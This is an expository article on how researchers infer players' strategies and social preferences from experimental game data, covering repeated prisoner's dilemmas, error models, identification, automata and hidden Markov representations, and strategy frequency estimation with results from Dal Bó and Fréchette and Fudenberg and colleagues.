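# Inferring Agents' Strategies and Social Preferences from Observed Game Play

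## From observed moves to strategies and motives

Game theorists usually predict moves from the players' goals and the rules of the game. Inferring strategies and social preferences is the reverse problem. A researcher starts with a record of moves, typically from a laboratory experiment with real money at stake, and tries to recover the rule each player followed (the strategy) and what the player cared about (the preferences). Different rules and motives often produce the same moves, so much of the work is determining which explanations the data can rule out.

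### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used these payoffs in one version of their experiment, with each point worth $0.006:

| Player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 40 | S = 12 |
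| Player defects | T = 50 | P = 25 |

The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates (50 rather than 40) or defects (25 rather than 12), yet two defectors get 25 each when they could have had 40 each by cooperating. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, here 80 > 62, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

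A player who cares only about their own points has no reason to cooperate in a single play, but repetition can give them one. In the indefinitely repeated version, the same two people play together, and after each round a computer randomly determines whether they play another. The chance that they do is the continuation probability, δ, and the whole game against one partner is a supergame. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran sessions with δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4, which give supergames of two and four rounds on average.

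Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns an expected R/(1 − δ) points. Defecting from the start earns T in the first round and P in every later round, an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = (T − R)/(T − P) = 10/25 = 0.4. Both continuation probabilities in the experiment are higher than this, so a purely selfish player can do better by cooperating with such a partner.

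*Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) describes the standard versions of four other games that recur in this literature. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but most players give something. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. A selfish recipient would accept any positive offer, but many recipients reject low ones.

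In the trust game, an investor can send money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Selfish trustees would return nothing, and investors who foresaw this would send nothing. Bartoš and Levely cite a meta-analysis in which investors sent half their money on average and trustees returned about 37 percent of what they received.

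In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each member does best by giving nothing. With two players, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If each has 20 points to give or keep and the multiplier is 1.5, the payoffs are T = 35, R = 30, P = 20 and S = 15.

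### Action, strategy, preference and belief

An action is one move, such as cooperating in round 3. A strategy is a complete rule that gives an action after every possible history, including histories that never arise. Take a player and a partner who both cooperate for five rounds. The player may be following ALLC (always cooperate), TFT (tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) or GRIM (grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good). The five moves fit all of them perfectly. Now let the partner defect in round 6 and go back to cooperating in round 7. With C for cooperate and D for defect, the player's moves would be:

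| Round | Partner's move | ALLC | TFT | GRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | C | C | C | C |
| 6 | D | C | C | C |
| 7 | C | C | D | D |
| 8 | either | C | C | D |

ALLC's moves first differ from those of TFT and GRIM in round 7, and TFT and GRIM first differ from each other in round 8. Even at δ = 3/4, only 13 percent of supergames reach round 8. The partner has the same problem as the researcher. Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that someone playing TFT cannot distinguish opponents who use ALLC, TFT and GRIM, because none of them will defect first. They suggest that a player might randomize partly to find out which strategy the opponent is using.

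A player's strategy reflects their preferences, meaning how they rank outcomes. Camerer and Fehr (2004), in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, define social preferences as the way people rank different allocations of material payoffs. The term also covers reciprocity, where the ranking depends on how others have behaved. For example, a trustee may return money to an investor who was generous and keep it from one who was not. Different preferences can produce the same strategy. A GRIM player may cooperate to protect future points, or may like helping a partner until the partner defects.

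A player's actions also depend on a fourth unknown, what the player expects the partner to do. For example, suppose that δ = 3/4 and that players care only about their own points, choose between GRIM and ALLD (always defect), and believe their partner will play one of the two. GRIM earns an expected 160 points against a GRIM partner and 87 against an ALLD partner, while ALLD earns 125 and 100. GRIM is therefore the better choice if the player believes the chance of a GRIM partner is above 13/48, or about 27 percent. A player who puts that chance at 40 percent opens with cooperation, and one who puts it at 10 percent opens with defection, though their preferences are identical. At δ = 1/2 the cut-off rises to 72 percent.

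Beliefs can also hide a difference in preferences. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considered proposers in an ultimatum game who have one of two goals. Some want the largest expected payoff for themselves. Others maximize the expected product of the two players' payoffs, which he treats as a strong form of fairness. He combined each goal with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. For a sum of $100 the best offers come out as follows:

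| Believed chance of acceptance | Own payoff only | Product of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. Experimenters had commonly interpreted even offers as evidence that proposers value fairness. In Manski's example, that inference isn't justified without also knowing what proposers believed about responders.

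Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this with a large representative Dutch sample, combining choices in the ultimatum game with the proposers' stated expectations. The resulting preference estimates can be no more accurate than the reported beliefs. Researchers can also study decisions that don't depend on beliefs about the other player's reply. A responder in the ultimatum game knows the payoffs from accepting and rejecting, and a dictator knows the payoffs from each possible split.

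*Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, by Castillo, Cross and Freer, assumes that people prefer an allocation if it raises both payoffs and raises their own by at least as much as the other person's, and that proposers expect responders to share this preference. These assumptions are enough to test whether a proposer's choices fit some consistent ranking, without assuming that the proposer's beliefs are correct, but they don't reveal the whole ranking.

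### Likelihood and models of error

Real players slip, experiment and lose concentration. A rule that prescribes one action with certainty gives probability zero to any record containing a single departure from it, so researchers attach a model of error to each candidate explanation and then compare likelihoods. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability that it would have produced exactly the recorded moves. (This differs from the probability that the explanation is true, which also depends on how plausible it was to begin with.)

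One standard model is the tremble. The player takes the prescribed action with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε, where ε is below one half. If trembles are independent from round to round, and F of a player's N moves match the strategy, then

likelihood = (1 − ε)^F × ε^(N − F).

With ε = 0.05, the five rounds of cooperation have a likelihood of 0.95^5, about 0.77, under ALLC, TFT and GRIM. Under ALLD, the likelihood is 0.05^5, about 2.5 million times smaller. The five moves are therefore enough to rule out ALLD, but they don't help distinguish among the other three strategies.

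The same pattern appears in real data. Bland's *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* applies this formula to data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. Of one participant's 25 moves, 21 match ALLD, 13 match TFT and 13 match GRIM. At ε = 0.1, the likelihood under ALLD is about 43 million times the likelihood under either alternative. TFT and GRIM have equal likelihoods at any ε because the formula uses only the number of matches. Estimates of how many people in a population use each strategy start from this calculation.

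The tremble takes no account of what a mistake costs. The logit choice rule does, and researchers tend to use it when they are estimating preferences. The probability of choosing action a is

Pr(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(b)),

where u is the (expected) utility of an action and the sum runs over every available action b. The precision λ governs how reliably the player picks the better option. At λ = 0 choices are random, and as λ grows the best action becomes nearly certain.

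Under the logit rule with λ = 0.1, a selfish responder in an ultimatum game whose utility is money in dollars accepts an offer of $40 about 98 percent of the time and an offer of $10 only 73 percent of the time. With a tremble of 0.05 instead, the responder would accept both offers 95 percent of the time. So when responders reject a quarter of low offers, the cause could be a dislike of unequal splits or simple error on a decision with little at stake. But a selfish responder who follows the logit rule accepts any positive offer at least half the time, whatever λ is, so explaining rejection rates above one half requires another motive or a different account of the mistakes.

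### Identification

Likelihoods rank explanations on the data in hand, while identification concerns what even unlimited data of the same kind could settle. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks roughly whether someone who knew the whole population from which the data come would know the parameter. The data identify a parameter if no other value of it would generate the same distribution. Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, gives the usual mathematical form, that the mapping from parameter values to data distributions is one-to-one. Two explanations are observationally equivalent in a given situation if they predict the same observable behavior there.

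ALLC, TFT and GRIM are observationally equivalent among players who never defect and never err, so observing more of their supergames does not help to distinguish the strategies. Trembles, or accidental defections, can eventually separate them because the strategies respond differently to a defection, but this evidence may accumulate slowly. If two players who use these strategies each tremble 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of five-round supergames will contain no defection before the final round, and those supergames cannot help to separate the three.

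Identification also depends on the researcher's assumptions. If Manski's six types were the only possible proposers, an offer of $25 would reveal a selfish proposer with the most optimistic of the three beliefs. If a seventh type would also offer $25, the offer would no longer reveal which of the two types made it.

Even unlimited choice data cannot determine the origin of a player's utility function (where zero lies) or its scale (the size of a unit). Adding the same constant to the utility of every action multiplies the numerator and denominator of the logit formula by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling every utility and halving λ leaves each product λ × u, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. Researchers have to fix the origin and scale by convention, for instance by giving one dollar of the player's own money a utility of one. The convention matters when they compare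 people. If they instead set λ to one for everybody, a player with large estimated utilities may care more about the outcomes or may merely make fewer mistakes.

The same freedom lets researchers compare different prisoner's dilemmas on a common scale. Subtracting P from each payoff and dividing by R − P turns the game above into one with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.67 and S = −0.87. People may still behave differently when an experimenter rescales their money, because at a fixed λ higher stakes should mean fewer errors. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked this with data from 15 papers. They found no statistically significant effect of the size or starting point of the payoff scale on first-round cooperation in the supergames they examined.

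### When the situation changes

Players who are observationally equivalent in the situation studied can behave quite differently elsewhere. For example, two people may have identical records of cooperation at δ = 3/4, though one is selfish and farsighted and the other is willing to give up some points for the partner's sake. If they are told that the next round is the last, the selfish player will defect, since defecting yields 50 points instead of 40 and there are no later rounds to consider, while the other may well keep cooperating.

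Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared randomly ending games with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds substantially reduced opportunistic play. According to the later survey, cooperation was four times as common at a continuation probability of δ = 3/4 as in games played once. Unconditional kindness cannot explain a change that large. Either selfish foresight or a wish to cooperate with those who cooperate could explain it, since a longer horizon gives people reason to expect more cooperation from others.

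A new partner can also reveal differences between strategies. Against someone who always defects, a TFT player collects 12 points in the first round and 25 in each later round, while an ALLC player collects 12 in every round.

Changing the payoffs can similarly help distinguish motives. Lowering the reward for mutual cooperation from 40 to 32 raises the minimum continuation probability (δ) at which selfish players can sustain cooperation from 0.4 to 0.72. At δ = 1/2, a selfish player who cooperated when the reward was 40 can no longer do so in equilibrium, while a player who values the partner's points might continue. When Dal Bó and Fréchette ran the version with the lower reward, cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience. With a reward of 40, cooperation is possible in equilibrium at δ = 1/2 but not guaranteed, and a participant who defects may be selfish or may doubt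 that the partner will cooperate.

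## How a repeated-game strategy is written down for estimation

To calculate the likelihood of a strategy, a researcher has to know what it prescribes after every history in the data. Listing every history is practical only for very short games. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 possible histories by the start of round 6. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that treating every history as a separate situation preserves all the information, but the number of situations grows exponentially. Researchers therefore use shorter descriptions that group histories together. Each description can express only some strategies, and the others will never appear among the estimates.

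### Finite automata

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had players choose simple machines to play the game for them. A machine has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state prescribes an action, and the current state and the partner's move together determine the next state. TFT and GRIM need two states each:

| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
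|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| TFT | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| GRIM | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| GRIM | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |

The two machines differ in a single entry. A TFT player in state 2 returns to state 1 as soon as the partner cooperates, and a GRIM player never does. ALLC and ALLD need only one state. A player who punishes a defection for exactly three rounds needs four states, because three of them have to count the rounds of punishment. (T2, a two-round version that Dal Bó and Fréchette included in their estimates, needs three.)

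Two GRIM players who cooperate throughout never enter state 2. In Rubinstein's model, each state slightly lowers a player's payoff, so either player would gain by dropping state 2, and a pair of GRIM machines is not an equilibrium. A researcher also cannot learn from their moves what either player would do in state 2.

### Memory-one vectors

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperation describe it completely. The table gives them for the strategies that recur in this literature, with the player's own action first, following the notation of Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*:

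| Strategy | First round | After cc | After cd | After dc | After dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious TFT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous TFT | 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-grim | free | about 0.9 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |

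A win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player repeats their last action after earning the temptation payoff (T) or the reward (R), and switches after earning the sucker's payoff (S) or the punishment (P). If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. Two tit-for-tat (TFT) players would take turns defecting until another accident. Generous TFT can end this alternation by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects.

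The 32 vectors containing only zeros and ones are pure strategies. Semi-grim and generous TFT are behavior strategies, in which the player makes new random draws during the game. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a pure strategy before each supergame and follows it to the end. Someone who draws ALLC for 30 percent of supergames and TFT for the rest would respond the same way to every cd within a supergame, apart from trembles, whereas a semi-grim player might cooperate after one cd and defect after the next. Supergames in which a player faces cd more than once are therefore the most direct way to distinguish mixed from behavior strategies.

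Backhaus and Breitmoser interpret semi-grim as the behavior of someone who expects cooperation after cc, expects defection after dd, and is unsure after cd and dc. In the second halves of sessions from 12 experiments, participants cooperated 97 percent of the time after cc, 33 percent after cd, 38 percent after dc and 4 percent after dd. A mix of people playing different strategies can also produce such averages, and researchers disagree about how many individuals play semi-grim.

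*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* gives the general formula for adding trembles to a vector, in which each probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.05, TFT becomes (0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05). These trembles are equally common after every history, whereas a semi-grim player's choices are much less predictable after cd and dc than after cc and dd. Backhaus and Breitmoser use this difference to distinguish behavior strategies from pure strategies with errors. This works only if errors are equally likely after every history, because a GRIM player who trembles 10 percent of the time after cc and dd but 30 percent after cd and dc has exactly the semi-grim probabilities.

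### Where the versions of GRIM disagree

As long as a GRIM player makes no mistakes, the vector and the automaton prescribe the same moves. After a tremble they can differ. Rubinstein's machine responds only to the partner's moves, so a player who defects by accident goes back to cooperating. The more common definition, which counts a defection by either player, requires a machine whose transitions depend on both players' moves. The memory-one vector differs from both machines, because it prescribes cooperation after any round of cc, whatever happened earlier. In round 3 the prescriptions are:

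| What happened in rounds 1 and 2 | Rubinstein's machine | Machine that uses both moves | Memory-one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc, then dc (the player defected by accident) | C | D | D |
| cd, then cc (the player cooperated by accident) | D | D | C |

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the partner defects once, then cooperates in every round. Under the vector, a punishing GRIM player has a 5 percent chance each round of cooperating by accident, which ends the punishment. Under either machine, the punishment is permanent. The two versions of TFT don't differ in this way, because both depend only on the partner's last move.

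A similar discrepancy affects ALLC. Backhaus and Breitmoser write it as (1,1,1,0,0), which they note is equivalent in behavior to the conventional (1,1,1,1,1). The two are equivalent for a player who never defects, because that player never reaches dc or dd. But after an accidental defection, a player using (1,1,1,0,0) keeps defecting until they cooperate by accident.

### Hidden Markov models

People may also change strategy partway through a game. A hidden Markov model represents this with a set of states that the researcher can't observe, each with its own probability of choosing each action. The model specifies the probability of starting in each state and of moving from any state to any other. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a version for computer programs in which these transitions depend on the previous round's moves,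 which makes the model a finite automaton with random transitions and random actions.

For example, a player might switch between TFT and ALLD and tremble 10 percent of the time. The player is equally likely to start with either strategy, and before each later round keeps the current one with probability 0.8. The partner always cooperates, and the player's three moves are C, C, D. Eight sequences of strategies could have produced these moves. The likelihood is the sum, over all eight, of the probability that the player follows that sequence and makes these moves.

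The forward algorithm calculates this sum without listing the sequences. After each round it stores one number for each strategy, the joint probability that the player made the moves observed so far and is now using that strategy. To update the numbers, it multiplies them by the switching probabilities, adds up the ways of arriving at each strategy, and multiplies by the probability of the new move:

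| Round | Move | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 2 | C | (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.333 | (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.013 |
| 3 | D | (0.333 × 0.8 + 0.013 × 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.0269 | (0.333 × 0.2 + 0.013 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.0693 |

The likelihood is 0.0269 + 0.0693 = 0.0962, and the probability that the player was using ALLD in round 3 is 0.0693/0.0962, or 72 percent. There is still a 27 percent chance that the player used TFT throughout and the defection was a tremble. Without switching, the likelihood would be only 0.045, but a model with switching has an extra parameter to fit the data. With four states and 200 rounds, there are about 10^120 possible state sequences, but the forward algorithm takes only a few thousand multiplications.

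Researchers can also let players switch strategies only between supergames, as Backhaus and Breitmoser do. If the probability of keeping the same strategy is one, every player has a fixed type, which is the usual assumption when estimating how many people use each strategy. If the next strategy doesn't depend on the current one, the player is using a mixed strategy.

Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, applied the method to 110 students, each of whom played one of two games for 200 rounds against a computer. In one game, the row player wins points from the column player when their moves match (one point if both choose Left, two if both choose Right). In equilibrium each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time at random, which leaves the opponent with nothing to gain by favoring either move. The computer always played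 this way, though the students didn't know it. For the students the model had four hidden states, and it gave these shares at the start and in the long run:

| State (probability of Left) | Row, start | Row, long run | Column, start | Column, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Right (0) | 8% | 5% | 4% | 18% |
| Even odds (1/2) | 61% | 27% | 16% | 39% |
| Equilibrium (2/3) | 19% | 55% | 74% | 36% |
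| Always Left (1) | 11% | 13% | 6% | 8% |

The starting shares are imprecise, with standard deviations of up to 14 percentage points, because each student has only one first round. The estimates of persistence are more precise. Row players in either randomizing state had about a 95 percent chance of staying there each round, compared with about 75 percent for the pure states. A typical spell therefore lasted 16 to 20 rounds in a randomizing state and four in a pure state.

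The label "equilibrium" for the third state depends on the researchers' choice to put 2/3 on the list. When they estimated the probabilities from the data instead, that state's probability was closer to 3/4 for row players. In the other game, the model with fixed probabilities predicted column players' last 100 moves less well than each player's own earlier frequency of Left did, and estimating the probabilities closed nearly all of the gap. Against this computer, both moves had the same expected payoff in every round, so the experiment can't show which strategies the students would have kept if a poor choice had cost them money.

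### Longer memory

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance sometimes changed the players' intended moves. Where cooperation was possible in equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning players did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning players tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

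Tit-for-two-tats is both lenient and forgiving. The player defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. As an automaton, it has three states. The player cooperates in states 1 and 2 and defects in state 3. Each defection by the partner moves the player up one state, as far as state 3, and any cooperation by the partner returns the player to state 1. No memory-one vector can represent this strategy, because the response to a defection depends on the round before it. Lenient grim-2 is lenient but unforgiving, since the player defects for good after two consecutive rounds with a defection.

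A behavior strategy can produce play that looks like it comes from a longer memory. Suppose a player overlooks one defection and retaliates after a second. A tit-for-two-tats player always does this if there are no trembles. A semi-grim player who cooperates after cd with probability 0.3 does so 21 percent of the time. One such episode is therefore weak evidence for a two-round memory.

Longer memory also requires many more parameters. A general memory-two strategy has 21 cooperation probabilities (one for the first round, four for the second and 16 for later rounds), and a memory-three strategy has 85. There are 32 pure memory-one strategies and about 2.1 million pure memory-two strategies. A four-state hidden Markov model has 19 free parameters even if its transitions ignore the partner's moves.

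Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, use a more compact notation. Their participants wrote if-then rules triggered by recent outcomes, and when several rules applied, the longest determined the move. TFT takes four rules, tit-for-two-tats six and tit-for-three-tats ten. Participants could add a single exception based on a long history without specifying a response to every other history of the same length.

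### Histories that players rarely reach

Extra parameters are harder to estimate because players rarely reach some histories. For example, two players who cooperate throughout a supergame only show what they do in the first round and after mutual cooperation (cc). Their moves can't distinguish among the eight pure memory-one strategies that begin (1,1), since all eight cooperate in both situations.

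Longer games don't necessarily help identify a player's strategy. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had 92 people play 100 rounds with a fixed partner. Two of the groups they identified differed in how they responded to defection during the first 25 rounds, then settled into mutual cooperation for the rest of the game. The last 75 rounds therefore contain almost no information about how these players would have responded to a defection. Further rounds also add no direct evidence about how a player opens, because each supergame has only one opening move.

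Even in the large collection of experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser analyzed, only 448 of more than 1,900 participants made at least five decisions after cd in the second half of their session, and 937 did after cc. Five decisions give only a rough estimate of one person's probability of cooperating. Someone with a pure strategy who trembles 10 percent of the time has only a 59 percent chance of making the same choice in all five.

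Treating such small samples as if they revealed each person's strategy can create types that don't exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people tossing a fair coin four times each, then grouped them by their share of heads. The procedure always produced at least three groups, typically with heads rates near 15, 50 and 85 percent. When they used a model that accounted for the number of tosses, they correctly found only one group.

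Rarely used rules can still affect the outcome. Romero and Rosokha found that many participants in games with δ = 0.95 wrote rules to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, though their strategies otherwise resembled TFT, GRIM or ALLD. In simulations, these rules lowered cooperation but sometimes left the standard strategy estimates unchanged. If a rule takes effect after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, at most 6 percent of supergames can trigger it at δ = 3/4, compared with 60 percent at δ = 0.95.

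Experimenters can make rare histories more common by altering moves at random, as Fudenberg and colleagues did. But the responses estimated from such a game may differ from those players would use without the noise. Someone who would retaliate at once in an error-free game may forgive a first defection that could have been an accident.

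## Estimating how many players use each strategy

Few players make enough decisions after each kind of history for a researcher to work out their individual strategies. The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) therefore pools data across players. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes every player uses one of them with occasional trembles, and estimates the share of players who use each. SFEM is a finite mixture model, in which a population consists of a few types in unknown proportions. Bland's *Application* traces the method to the experiments of Dal Bó and Fréchette and of Fudenberg and colleagues.

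### From matches to probabilities

For each round, the researcher works out what each candidate prescribes, given what actually happened earlier in the supergame. If the partner plays C, D, C and the player plays C, C, D, all three of the player's moves match TFT and only the last matches ALLD. Suppose that players tremble with probability ε, that player i makes N_i moves, that F_is of them match strategy s, and that a share p_s of the population uses that strategy. Then

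likelihood for player i = Σ_s p_s × (1 − ε)^F_is × ε^(N_i − F_is).

The sample's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these values. The estimates are the shares and the ε that maximize it. With six candidate strategies, the model has six free parameters regardless of the number of players. These are ε and five of the shares, because the shares must add up to one.

The table gives the matches for two participants in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, each of whom made 25 moves. The first is the participant whose moves served as an example earlier. (T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds, is not tit-for-two-tats, although *Application* gives it that name.)

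| Strategy | First participant | Sixth participant |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 21 | 13 |
| ALLC | 4 | 12 |
| GRIM | 13 | 5 |
| TFT | 13 | 11 |
| WSLS | 8 | 11 |
| T2 | 9 | 9 |

The estimated tremble probability in their treatment was about 0.06, so each additional choice that a strategy matches multiplies its likelihood by 0.94/0.06, or 15.7. ALLD matches eight more of the first participant's choices than TFT does, so its likelihood is about 3.6 billion times as large, or (0.94/0.06)^8. The original estimates for this treatment were 92 percent ALLD and 8 percent TFT. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this participant used ALLD rather than TFT are therefore 0.92/0.08 times 3.6 billion, or about 42 billion to one.

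The shares matter more when a player's moves are weaker evidence of their strategy. If TFT matched just one more of a player's moves than ALLD did, the same shares would give a 58 percent chance that the player used TFT.

The sixth participant cooperated in 12 of 25 rounds. ALLD still matches the most choices, and the odds favor it over TFT by about 2,800 to one. But an ALLD player who trembles 6 percent of the time has less than a one in 100 million chance of cooperating that often. The odds can favor ALLD even though none of the candidates describes the player well, because they only compare the candidates with one another.

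### Finding the best shares

The researcher can't observe which strategy each player uses, so they can't estimate the shares by counting. The expectation-maximization algorithm instead estimates them by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current estimates of the shares and ε to calculate the probability that each player uses each strategy. The maximization step sets each strategy's share to the average of those probabilities across players, and sets ε to the expected fraction of moves that are trembles.

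For example, suppose that three players make ten moves each and the only candidates are ALLD and TFT. Player X matches ALLD ten times and TFT six times, player Y matches them five and nine times, and player Z eight and seven times. The algorithm starts with equal shares and ε = 0.1. X almost certainly uses ALLD and Y almost certainly uses TFT, so the calculation turns on Z:

| Iteration | Probability that Z uses ALLD | New share of ALLD | New ε |
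|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 63% | 0.103 |
| 2 | 94% | 65% | 0.102 |
| 3 | 94% | 65% | 0.102 |

The algorithm counts Z as 94 percent of an ALLD player and 6 percent of a TFT player, without having to assign Z to one strategy.

Each iteration raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution. Dvorak's *stratEst* describes an R package that makes short runs from different random starting points and continues from the best of them. The package represents each candidate strategy as a finite automaton, so researchers can change the list of strategies without rewriting the likelihood calculation. It can also estimate the choice probabilities of behavior strategies. The rules for moving between an automaton's states must be deterministic, which excludes hidden Markov models.

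### How the shares change with the payoffs

Dal Bó and Fréchette ran six treatments, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 or 48) with two continuation probabilities (δ = 1/2 or 3/4) and keeping the other payoffs fixed. They held three sessions of each treatment, with 266 New York University undergraduates in total. Each participant played between 23 and 77 supergames in a single treatment, with a new random partner each time.

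In the first supergame, between 34 and 57 percent of participants opened with cooperation, depending on the treatment. The differences between treatments grew with experience. To estimate strategies after most of this learning had taken place, the researchers used only supergames that began after a participant had played 110 rounds. Their maximum-likelihood estimates, in percent, were:

| | δ = 1/2, R = 32 | δ = 1/2, R = 40 | δ = 1/2, R = 48 | δ = 3/4, R = 32 | δ = 3/4, R = 40 | δ = 3/4, R = 48 |
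|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 92 | 78 | 53 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| TFT | 8 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 56 |
| ALLC | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| GRIM | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| WSLS | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tremble (ε) | 6 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Belief cut-off | none | 72 | 38 | 81 | 27 | 16 |

The last row gives each treatment's cut-off, which is the probability of meeting a GRIM partner above which a selfish player prefers GRIM to ALLD. The first treatment has no cut-off because cooperation is not possible in equilibrium. ALLD is common where the cut-off is high and rare where it is low. This pattern is expected if participants weighed the gains from cooperation against the risk of meeting a defector, but a participant who values the partner's points would also cooperate more readily as R rises.

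TFT was the most common cooperative strategy in every treatment. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that participants in a given treatment used only ALLD and TFT, but some participants may still have used other strategies. With R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the estimated share of GRIM was 27 percent with a standard error of 20 points, so the data are compatible with a true share of zero or of more than half.

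The method assumes that each player keeps the same strategy throughout the supergames in the sample. But participants were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely, depending on the treatment, to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. Someone who switched from ALLD to TFT partway through the sample would look like someone who kept one strategy but trembled often. Choosing late supergames reduces this problem but may not remove it.

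*Application* estimates the shares of the same six strategies by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution over the shares. Its results are averages over the plausible shares, while the original estimates are the single best-fitting set. In the first treatment, the ALLD share is 83 percent, compared with 92 percent in the original estimates. TFT has 9 percent, and each of the other strategies has 2 percent. The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary player for each strategy, so with 44 participants in the treatment, a strategy that nobody uses gets a share of about 1/50, or 2 percent. Both sets of estimates show much the same changes in play as R and δ vary.

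### Altering moves at random

In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, which made defections and responses to them much more common. Two players who always intend to cooperate have a 34 percent chance of completing four rounds without a defection, compared with 92 percent in the earlier example with 1 percent trembles. The continuation probability was 7/8, so players had more rounds in which to respond.

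Participants learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was intended. The researchers recorded both the intended and the actual moves, so they could compare each intended move with what a strategy prescribed after the actual history, without mistaking the computer's reversals for trembles. Even with those reversals excluded, the estimates imply that participants departed from their strategies in 9 to 12 percent of rounds when the error rate was 1/8.

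The experiment had 384 participants. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium. The researchers also ran the highest ratio with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. When asked after the session to describe their strategies, many participants said they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. The researchers therefore included lenient strategies in their list of 20 candidates. Eleven of the 20 had a share significantly above zero in at least one treatment.

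The table covers the last four supergames of each session. "Stayed" is how often a player cooperated in the round after a partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. "Returned" covers players who cooperated in the first round and later defected after their partner did. It is how often they went back to cooperating in the round after their own defection.

| Benefit/cost, error rate | Stayed | Returned | Lenient strategies | ALLD and suspicious TFT |
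|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1/8 | 17% or 29% | 15% | 18% | 43% |
| 2, 1/8 | 63% | 18% | 62% | 17% |
| 2.5, 1/8 | 67% | 33% | 60% | 19% |
| 4, 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 63% | 23% |
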